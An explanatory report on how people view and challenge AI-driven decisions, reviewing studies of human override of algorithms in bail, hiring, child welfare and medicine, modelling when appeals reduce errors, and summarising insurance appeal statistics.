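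People's views also depend on whether they like the outcome. In a 2020 experiment by Ruotong Wang and colleagues, people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this mattered more to them than learning that it was badly biased against some groups. Pan et al. (2022) showed US Facebook users decisions about what content to remove and varied whether the decision came from paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Users considered the expert panels more legitimate than the algorithm or the juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it.

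People's satisfaction depends largely on the result they got, so many will be unhappy even with a fair process, and many may be satisfied with an unfair one. A deployer that surveys everyone after a decision will mostly learn how many people it accepted. It would learn more by comparing people who got the same result through different processes.

Self-interest can also lead different applicants to prefer different decision-makers. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores above 70. A consistent system always gives a strong applicant 80 and a weaker one 60. A human reader gives the same scores on average, but they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The human will therefore reject the strong applicant about 16% of the time and accept the weaker one equally often. The strong applicant should prefer the system and the weaker one the human, even if neither cares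 about fairness or dignity. This holds only if the system's scores are accurate. A strong applicant whom the system always scores below 70 would be better off with the human.

### Organisations and professionals

Organisations that deploy AI systems often state their preferences in responses to government consultations. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to Australia's 2019 consultation, many of them from companies, universities and professional bodies. The researchers looked for differences between sectors and found no clear pattern.

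Organisations still disagreed on some points. National Australia Bank wanted the same rules on accountability and liability for human and AI decisions. It also warned that a human who remade a contested decision might introduce bias, and that other reviewers might not reach the same result. Adobe said a duty to review decisions internally could be hard on small businesses. The consultancy KPMG's Future AI Forum argued that victims shouldn't carry the whole burden of finding mistakes, and the Law Council of Australia doubted that contestability could mean much without a way to enforce it.

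Some submissions called for human review, and one individual claimed that everybody has a right to have a person make the final decision. Only a couple considered whether people could contest a decision within the AI system or through another AI. Few people in 2019 would have thought an AI system could read a complaint, so this is not good evidence of what the same organisations would want now.

The lack of a pattern between sectors is not very reassuring either. The government was proposing voluntary principles, and a company risks little by endorsing a principle it doesn't have to follow. When Colorado proposed binding duties, businesses objected to specific ones, as the US Chamber of Commerce's comments show. Few of the submissions also came from the groups that automated decisions affect most.

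Companies may also misjudge what their customers care about. In *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), Gizem Yalcin and colleagues reported ten studies of how people react when a company accepts or rejects their application, for example for a loan or a club membership. Accepted applicants reacted less positively if an algorithm had decided than if a human had. The difference was smaller for rejected applicants. Managers had not predicted this pattern.

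The researchers' explanation is that people like to take credit for a success and find this easier when a human has recognised their merits, but can blame a rejection on somebody else whether a human or an algorithm made the decision. If this is right, having a person make the decision does little to soften a refusal. But the studies measured how people felt about the decision and the company, not whether they wanted to challenge the result. Someone equally annoyed by a rejection from a human or an algorithm may still want a human to hear the appeal.

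Professionals who use AI systems in their work want to be able to change the output themselves. In a series of experiments published in 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict how well students had done on a standardised test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect, and they earned more money for better forecasts. In one experiment, about half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About 70% chose it when they could adjust each forecast, even if only by two percentile points, which was too little to improve it much.

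Sele and Chugunova (2022), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that when people had to delegate a decision completely, 66% preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate ones from a human. Giving people some control raised this share by 7 percentage points.

An organisation could let staff adjust a system's output to get them to adopt a good system they would otherwise ignore, but it could also use a token power of this kind to make them comfortable with a bad one. The user's control doesn't help the person being decided about unless the user notices the mistake. A loan officer who may move a score by two points will feel better about the system, but that doesn't help an applicant who has 580 and needs 600.

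Doctors use AI themselves and are also affected by other people's use of it, so they can consistently want both control over their own tools and protection from other people's. In the Australian consultation, submissions from the health sector discussed how clinicians could override an AI system's output. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists thought that patients should mainly use existing complaints bodies. But insurers also use AI to decide whether to pay for treatment that doctors have ordered. In a survey that the American Medical Association published in February 2025, 61% of physicians were worried that insurers' use of AI was increasing refusals.

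### Baseball and tennis

Professional sport offers a rare chance to see what people prefer after trying several arrangements. In baseball, an umpire judges whether a pitch the batter didn't swing at passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate. Cameras can now measure this more precisely than the umpire can.

Major League Baseball tried two systems in Triple-A, the highest level of the minor leagues. Under full automation, a machine judged every pitch and the umpire announced its call. Under the challenge system, the umpire judged every pitch, and the batter, pitcher or catcher could appeal a call to the machine, whose decision was final. In the league's own 2024 surveys, about six in ten players and team staff preferred the challenge system, and only about one in ten wanted full automation. Nearly half of fans preferred the challenge system, while about three in ten preferred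 full automation. The league dropped full automation from its Triple-A trials that summer and brought the challenge system into the major leagues for the 2026 season.

Rob Manfred, the league's commissioner, said that players valued framing, the catcher's skill at making a borderline pitch look like a strike. A machine that judges every pitch makes this skill worthless. Framing lets catchers influence the umpire, so the players' preference resembles the desire for control that Lyons and colleagues found among people who wanted human reviewers. Fans who enjoy framing don't regard it as cheating, but nobody would defend a benefits system by saying that it rewards skilled presentation.

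The challenge system also makes good use of scarce reviews. A team can lose only two challenges in a normal game and keeps any that it wins, so players save them for important calls that they believe are wrong. In a trial during spring training in 2025, players made about four challenges a game and won a little over half of them. Umpires get roughly 94% of calls right. If they judge about 150 pitches in a game, they make about nine mistakes, and players get about two of them corrected.

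Baseball players accepted a system that leaves most mistakes in place, although a more accurate one was available. They could accept this because most single pitches don't matter much and both teams suffer from bad calls, whereas a tenant can lose their only lease through one wrong decision. The players also had a machine ruling within about 15 seconds, a rule that both sides accepted and a clear view of the disputed pitch. Few people who challenge a decision about a loan or a benefit have any of these.

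In baseball, a human decides first and a machine makes the final decision, which is the reverse of what most defenders of human review have in mind. People who had tried this arrangement liked it. When a decision has a measurable right answer, people may not mind a machine ruling against them if they chose when to consult it.

Tennis began with a similar system in 2006, when players at major tournaments could challenge a line call and Hawk-Eye, which tracks the ball with cameras, settled the matter. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) found that umpires became more likely to call close balls in after these reviews were introduced, which changed the kind of mistakes they made. They had good reason to, because a wrong "out" call stops the rally, and a later correction can't fully restore it. If loan officers react to review in the same way, a right to challenge refusals could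 make them approve more borderline applicants in the first place.

Tennis has since gone further than baseball. The men's tour has required machines to make all line calls since 2025, and Wimbledon replaced its line judges that year. Players at these events can no longer challenge a line call, because the technology once used to review challenged calls now makes all of them. The French Open still uses human line judges.

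Most electronic line calls in tennis cause no trouble, but players lose the chance to contest those they think are wrong. At the Madrid Open in April 2025, Alexander Zverev disagreed with a call and photographed the mark that the ball had left on the clay. The umpire couldn't change the call and gave Zverev a warning for unsporting conduct. The machine may well have been right, since marks on clay can be misleading, but there was no official who could consider Zverev's evidence.

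At Wimbledon that summer, an operator switched off part of the system by mistake during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. Kartal hit a ball out, which should have won Pavlyuchenkova the game, but the system made no call. The umpire had the point replayed, and Pavlyuchenkova lost it and then the game. The organisers apologised and changed the system so operators could no longer switch off the tracking during a match. Even a very accurate system depends on the people who run it, and someone needs the authority to act when they make a mistake.

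The groups in these studies and trials want different things, partly because they face different decisions.

| Group | What they tend to want | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Job seekers | A human who decides, fewer wrongful rejections and a right to re-review | They value the process as well as the result, though some may overrate what the human does |
| People refused a loan | A quick review, by a human, in which they can take part | They want the reviewer to understand them, and hope to influence the result |
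| People facing a city's enforcement | A human who decides each case that the AI flags | They see such a process as more able and more honest, and can't take their case elsewhere |
| Consumers making everyday choices | Whichever decision-maker is cheaper, more accurate or faster | They have a mild preference for humans that practical benefits can outweigh |
| Parents of schoolchildren | Often an algorithm, though poorer and more conservative parents favour personal knowledge | They want help to go to pupils who need it, but disagree about who knows that best |
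| Professionals who use AI | The power to adjust or reject its output | They want some control, even when it barely improves the result |
| Organisations that deploy AI | Varied, but often the same review processes as for human decisions | They know those processes, and some worry about cost and inconsistent reviewers |
| Baseball players | A human who decides first and a machine that settles challenges | They want serious mistakes corrected without losing the human side of the game |

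## Whether human reviewers make decisions better or worse

Many people who want a human reviewer expect the reviewer to catch the system's mistakes. Researchers have tested this mainly by studying overrides, in which a judge, manager or doctor departs from a system's output without hearing a complaint from the person affected. They have done much less research on reviews that follow a challenge. Findings about overrides may not apply to these reviews, because a challenge can bring new evidence, and people who were wrongly refused may be more likely to challenge the decision.

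### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. Researchers can check whether released defendants came back to court and avoided another arrest, but, as with refused loans, nobody finds out what the detained defendants would have done. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. A 2025 article from the Minneapolis Fed suggests that the problem may push decision-makers to be harsh, since nobody can see which harsh decisions were mistakes.

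The problem can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose a judge jails 50 defendants because they made threats, but the algorithm would have released them because the threats aren't in its data. A test that uses only released defendants leaves these 50 out, so the algorithm looks safer than it would be in use.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gets around this problem with data from New York City, where cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges release more defendants than others. Lenient judges therefore release many defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and those defendants' outcomes are on record. The researchers started with the defendants lenient judges had released, had an algorithm choose which of them to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. In their simulations,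 the algorithm could cut misconduct before trial by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to about 42% without more misconduct.

This result is old but still influential. It comes from comparing an algorithm with judges who decided without it, so it doesn't show what happens when a judge can see and overrule the algorithm's recommendation.

### Judges and managers who overrule a score

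Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who could override recommendations, based on a risk score, to release or detain defendants. The data covered 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city from 2016 to 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

The researchers again relied on the near-random assignment of cases, using the pattern across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if a judge had released everyone below a given score. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges didn't look worse just because they released more people.

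At the same release rates, the judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by overriding at random.

The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to start jailing low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

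These judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video link and usually lasted less than five minutes, so defendants had almost no chance to tell them anything. The study is therefore strong evidence against letting most officials overrule a score after reading a written report, but much weaker evidence against appeals. It still gives a reason for caution about appeals. The report included facts that the score ignored, such as details of the charges, and most of the judges seem to have used such facts badly, so new information raised in an appeal would help only if the reviewer could tell which parts of it mattered.

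In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge made fewer mistakes in bail decisions than an algorithm would have made alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 decisions, about half of which were randomly chosen for the judge to see the algorithm's recommendation. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 75% when the judge had. Seeing it made no difference to how often the judge was wrong. The algorithm's extra mistakes would mostly have been demanding cash bail from people who would have behaved well without it. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

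The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Wisconsin algorithm recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, and the researchers counted this against the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences by comparing judges with an algorithm at equal release rates. An algorithm can rank people well by risk and still make poor decisions because somebody set the cut-off too low. A human who softens its recommendations may then improve the results without being better at identifying who is dangerous.

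Hiring managers have a mixed record too. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and the people they hired afterwards stayed longer in their jobs. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. Among 445 managers and about 400,000 applicants, managers who more often chose a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red over either, hired workers who left sooner. In the firms that measured output, the researchers found no evidence that these workers made up for leaving sooner by being more productive.

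How long workers stayed is a sensible measure here, because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first few weeks in paid training. But the firms' data didn't include job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have overruled the test. The study also didn't cover rejected applicants who asked to be reconsidered.

### When staff know something the system doesn't

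Green concluded from the research that people mostly can't catch an algorithm's mistakes. The best counterexample comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 using government records on the family. A technical fault made the tool treat some of those records as blank, so staff saw wrong scores.

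In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families largely agreed with these choices. They accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The social workers' decisions are a fairly independent check, though they don't prove that a child was in danger.

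Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated reports with these scores noticeably less often only in the highest band, where staff often needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

Although nobody had challenged these scores, this study resembles an appeal more closely than the others do, because the staff had heard the call, which contained facts the tool didn't use, and could look up the correct records themselves. They had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who have only ever worked with a score would do as well. This is a serious question for any organisation that keeps a human in charge for decades.

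Human discretion can also protect people from arbitrary features of a system. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) used 19,545 applications in an experiment at a selective US college. They built two about equally accurate models, trained on slightly different past data. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and the researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw.

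Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers were largely unaffected by which score they saw. That is probably right for large effects, but the data are also compatible with an increase of a full percentage point. Because only about 4% of these applicants got in, such an increase would raise an applicant's odds by about a quarter. The experiment also wasn't designed to show whether the officers chose well, because a college weighs many aims and there is no single right answer.

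The effect of human discretion on fairness also varies. Lee and colleagues describe another study of the Allegheny hotline, in which staff narrowed the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children from 20% under the tool alone to 9%. They also describe a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges set harsher terms than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

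### Automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. It can cause *omission errors*, where people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and *commission errors*, where they act on a wrong output despite evidence against it. The main risk for a reviewer hearing an appeal is a commission error, in which they uphold a wrong refusal because the system recommended it. The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, where people stop using a system after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that studies of automation bias mostly concern tasks where people could find the answer themselves, such as reading a scan, while studies of aversion mostly concern predictions of what people will do. This may be why doctors often follow a system's wrong suggestions while judges often ignore correct ones.

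According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 medical review, the clearest estimate of how much wrong AI advice affects doctors' judgments comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced radiologists' from 82% to 46%. Because the researchers used no AI and chose the error rate, the experiment shows how far doctors may follow bad advice, but not how often a real product would mislead them.

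Other studies report much smaller effects. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists read lung tissue with AI help. They did worse after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6% of observations, and in 0.2% they had adopted a wrong answer from it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts assessing tissue samples gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and used its advice to correct their own mistakes in only 29. Time pressure didn't make them follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

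These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on how often the AI was wrong. For example, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 736 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of these the doctor switched to a wrong answer. Those 17 are about 2% of all the answers but 35% of the 48 cases, and the 35% is more relevant to someone appealing against a wrong decision.

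Doctors were more likely to abandon a right answer when they thought the AI's sources supported its wrong one. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but the pattern is worrying for appeals against systems that write fluent justifications. A wrong refusal that cites clause 14 of the lease may be harder to overturn than one that gives only a score of 0.6. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably prevent this.

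People may also follow a system because it protects them from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for mistakes when they could point to the algorithm. A reviewer who upholds a system's refusal has the same excuse, and training them to think harder wouldn't remove it.

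People do not always defer to an algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in court decisions, describes a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after getting an algorithm's advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that specialists had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes.

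### Adding a human to a better system

Whether a human improves on a system depends heavily on which of them is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments comparing the performance of humans, AI systems and the two together. On average, humans with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations.

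When humans were better than the AI, humans and AI together did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a human made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Both patterns appear in two tasks from the same experiment, in which the AI was right 73% of the time.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
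| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. People who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one, for example, don't know when to overrule an AI that can. Similarly, according to Lee and colleagues' summary of the Sele and Chugunova experiment mentioned earlier, people monitoring a system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

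Those experiments mostly predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, repeats the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract their results. It covers 420 papers and 1,955 measured effects. Humans with AI again did better than humans alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 effects because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, which is roughly what happens when a reviewer checks a document and leaves the risk calculation to the system.

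Trials with doctors show the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed patients from written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76% and the rest scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI opinions did improve doctors' diagnoses, though the doctors with AI still didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

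The figures from Chanda and colleagues are consistent with this. The AI was right on about 88% of the 192 questions for which three doctors rated the sources, while doctors who had seen its answers got 83% right over the whole study. The AI was built on Llama 4 Scout, which is far weaker than the best models available now.

In most such trials the human and the AI see the same written case, so the human can add only judgment. An appeal can add new evidence, but an AI reviewer could read that too. Human reviewers would therefore be more accurate than AI reviewers only if they used the evidence better, and the experiments with AI judges give little reason to assume that they do.

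### When review reduces errors

The condition given in the case for finality also shows how common mistakes must be among the challenged decisions for review to help. If *p* is the share of those decisions that are wrong, *s* the share of the wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of the right ones that the reviewer mistakenly reverses, review reduces errors when

*ps* > (1 − *p*)*f*, which is the same as *p* > *f* / (*s* + *f*).

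A reviewer who can't tell right refusals from wrong ones reverses both equally often, so review helps only if more than half of the challenged refusals are wrong. If a reviewer reverses 80% of wrong refusals and 10% of right ones, review helps when more than about 11% of the challenged refusals are wrong. Good evidence lowers this threshold by helping the reviewer reverse more wrong refusals without reversing more right ones.

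Suppose automation bias leads a reviewer to approve half of the system's refusals without thinking and consider the rest properly. Both *s* and *f* fall by half, so the break-even point stays at 11%, but review does half as much good above that point and half as much harm below it. A reviewer who always agrees with the system has no effect on its decisions.

In an invented example, a system refuses 40,000 applications. 40% of the people it wrongly refuses appeal, as do 5% of those it rightly refuses. Among those who appeal, the reviewer again corrects 80% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly reverses 10% of the right ones. The result depends on the system's accuracy.

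| | 5% of refusals are wrong | 0.5% of refusals are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 2,000 | 200 |
| Appeals by wrongly refused people | 800 | 80 |
| Appeals by rightly refused people | 1,900 | 1,990 |
| All appeals | 2,700 | 2,070 |
| Share of appeals that are justified (*p*) | 30% | 4% |
| Errors corrected | 640 | 64 |
| Errors added | 190 | 199 |
| Effect of review | 450 fewer errors | 135 more errors |

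The reviewer is equally good in both columns, and wrongly refused people are eight times as likely to appeal as rightly refused ones. Review still does harm in the second column because there are so few mistakes left to correct. With these numbers, review does as much good as harm when about 1.5% of refusals are wrong.

The overturn rate falls from 31% to 13%, and three-quarters of the reversals at that lower rate are mistakes. An outsider couldn't tell this from the rate alone, and might take 13% as proof that the system still makes plenty of mistakes that review corrects.

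Counting errors treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant as equally bad, which they often aren't. A tenant who wrongly loses a lease may lose their home, while a landlord who wrongly keeps a tenant may lose some rent. In the second column, review is still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is at least 3.1 times as bad as a wrongful grant (199 ÷ 64). Many people would accept that ratio for a home or a disability benefit, but it is harder to defend when a wrongful grant takes a place from someone who deserved it.

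Better AI therefore raises the standard that reviewers must meet. If 5% of refusals are wrong and a reviewer corrects 80% of those, the reviewer can mistakenly reverse up to a third of the correct refusals and still reduce errors. The limit falls to about 3% when 0.5% of refusals are wrong, and to about 0.3% when 0.05% are wrong. Few of the judges and managers in these studies seem capable of such accuracy.

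This calculation assumes that only the system's accuracy changes. If the remaining mistakes come mostly from missing facts that a document can prove, reviewers will find them easier to correct. Organisations can also make reviewers stricter. Suppose the reviewer in the second column reverses a refusal only on new evidence they have checked, and so corrects 60% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly reverses 2% of the right ones. Review then corrects 48 errors and adds about 40, so it reduces errors slightly. But 32 of the 80 wrongly refused people lose their appeals, instead of 16. The more generous reviewer would be better only if a wrongful refusal were about ten times as bad as a wrongful grant.

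## Whether wronged people manage to challenge a decision

A reviewer can correct a wrong decision only if it reaches them, which usually depends on the person it harmed challenging it. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) divides an idealised challenge into six stages. A person discovers a harmful decision, gets an explanation, considers whether to object and makes an argument. The system then provides a justification, and someone settles the dispute.

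Some wronged people drop out at each step of challenging a decision, and the losses multiply. Suppose a person has to learn of the decision, learn that AI shaped it, find the error, file a challenge and get a proper hearing. If 80% of the people who reach each step complete it, only 33% complete all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If half complete each step, about 3% complete all five.

Real disputes are messier than the six stages suggest. Diakopoulos cites research by Pi and colleagues (2026) on dozens of disputes, in which the organisations running the systems denied responsibility, played down the harm, withheld information or blamed their own staff. Some restricted how people could complain. Diakopoulos concludes that a challenge depends on power, because the person needs somebody who can make the organisation answer.

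### Learning that there is something to challenge

People may not know that a decision has been made about them. A tenant whose lease isn't renewed will find out soon enough, but a job applicant whom a program screens out may hear nothing, and can't tell a rejection from a slow employer. When a platform quietly shows a shop's posts to fewer people, the owner may think the drop in attention is due to the shop's photographs.

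Even people who know the result may not know that AI played a part. An applicant who thinks a recruiter disliked their CV, when in fact a program scored it, will probably rewrite it rather than ask what data the program used. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, list poor notice among the common barriers, along with opaque explanations and unclear routes of appeal. Some laws now require notice, though their terms vary a good deal.

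One job applicant got past these barriers by applying twice. According to a complaint by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the online tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected the applicant, who then reapplied with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details and got an interview. The commission alleged that the company's software automatically rejected older applicants, and iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 in 2023. The alleged rule was easy to expose because it was a simple age limit. Few people would think of applying twice, and a system that weighed hundreds of features would be much harder to catch this way.

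### Why an explanation may not reveal the mistake

Suppose a lender gives one point for every 1,000 of yearly income, deducts 15 points for a past default and approves anyone with at least 25 points. An applicant earns 37,000 and has a default on file, so their score is 22. The lender tells the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been 3,000 higher.

This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Software usually produces one by searching for the smallest such change. The explanation is true, and it is good advice for someone seeking algorithmic recourse, who could look for better-paid work and apply again.

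But suppose the default belongs to someone else with the same name. Without it, the applicant has 37 points and passes easily. The explanation doesn't mention the default, because the software counts a small rise in income as a smaller change than deleting a default. The applicant might spend a year trying to earn more when a letter about mistaken identity would have been enough.

A lender could give several counterfactuals, but it would have to choose which. Huang and Grote think a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual that shows a problem, even if it isn't the smallest change. They point out that checking for discrimination one characteristic at a time can miss it. A model might still reject an applicant if only their race were changed to white, or only their gender to male, but accept them if both were changed. With *n* characteristics that should not matter, there are 2ⁿ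 − 1 combinations to check, which is 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. A company can also pick the explanations that make it look best, which other researchers call "explanation hacking".

The same explanation can also help one person and be useless to another. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. Knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview helped, but he also needed evidence that his illness had lowered the score and that it didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the claim about his work. Another applicant with the same score and explanation might have no such reports.

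People often try to find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. For example, an explanation might imply that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, which seems absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for three popular explanation methods, such a conflict shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's data. The decision about this applicant could still be right. Since most models have errors somewhere, the conflict is a weak argument for reversing a decision, even when the common-sense rule is correct.

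They identify three stronger kinds of evidence. The first is proof that the data are wrong, and the second is proof of an important fact that the system left out, like the new job of the tenant mentioned earlier. The third is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so the same process can produce many models with similar accuracy but different answers for particular people.

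Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 40 would approve the applicant while 60 would refuse. The lender's own rule, applied with the true probability of repayment, has only one right answer. If that answer is to refuse, 40 of the models are wrong, and if it is to approve, 60 are. So a model picked at random from this set has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general:

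chance of error ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

This assumes that the data are accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used. Freiesleben and colleagues think such disagreement between models can justify reversing a refusal. It is a better reason to review the refusal than to reverse it, because the refusal may still be more likely right than wrong, and a lender that approved everyone its models disagreed about would in effect be lowering its threshold for approval.

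### Letting people test the system

Explanations give people what the organisation chooses to tell them. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes "counterfactual interrogation rights", which would let people submit changed inputs and see whether the decision changes, without seeing how the model works. The iTutorGroup applicant did roughly this. Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar proposal, as do Huang and Grote, who would limit the number of tests.

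The refused borrower could change "default: yes" to "default: no" and see the system approve the loan. In Huang and Grote's terms, that would be enough to trigger a review. To overturn the decision, the borrower would still have to show that the default was someone else's.

The borrower can test the effect of a default only if they know it is in their file, so they need to see their data first. They also can't test a fact for which the system has no field, which was the problem for the tenant with the new job. With unlimited tests, dishonest applicants would learn which lies to tell. Stewart suggests that licensed representatives could run the tests in high-risk areas, which would reduce this danger, but people would again need to find a representative.

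Stewart also analysed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, of which 120 had ended. People who got at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, while those who got none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and doesn't show that access causes success. The measure of access also partly reflects how strong the case was, because in borderline cases Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system.

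Plaintiffs in six cases against online platforms had full access to the evidence but lost every case, because a US law known as Section 230 protects platforms from much of the liability for what they host. Stewart lists other ways a challenge can fail after someone has found the error. There may be nowhere to send the challenge, the reviewer may have no standards to apply, or the organisation may admit the mistake but not correct the record.

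People also need to know why the organisation thinks its rule is acceptable. In Diakopoulos's example, a bank refuses a loan and explains that the applicant's debts are too high compared with their income. The justification is that the bank's responsible lending policy protects people from debts they can't afford. An applicant who knows only the explanation can dispute the figures, but one who also knows the justification can argue that a fair-lending rule should override the policy.

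Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rent out property to tourists about what they need to challenge a decision. Drawing on their work, Diakopoulos argues that people need to be able to discuss the decision with the organisation in plain language, and that groups can help because they have more information and can keep up the pressure for longer. A form with a 500-character box and no reply would not allow that discussion or provide a group's support.

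### How many people appeal, and how many win

US health insurance has some of the best public figures on appeals. Many insurers require *prior authorisation*, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will cover it. They use AI in some of these reviews, but the figures don't separate decisions shaped by AI from purely human ones, so they are evidence of how people respond to refusals in general.

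About half of the people in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, have private plans called Medicare Advantage. The health research organisation KFF reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that these plans wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests for prior authorization in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, or about 470,000, and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. The insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

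KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) provides newer figures, for 2025. They also cover Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, and the marketplace plans people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers a different kind of refusal, in which a marketplace insurer won't pay for care the patient has already had.

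| Type of refusal | Share refused | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, 2025 | 12% | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid, largest private insurers, 2025 | 14% | Not published | 47% |
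| Marketplace, largest insurers, 2025 | 18% | Not published | 43% |
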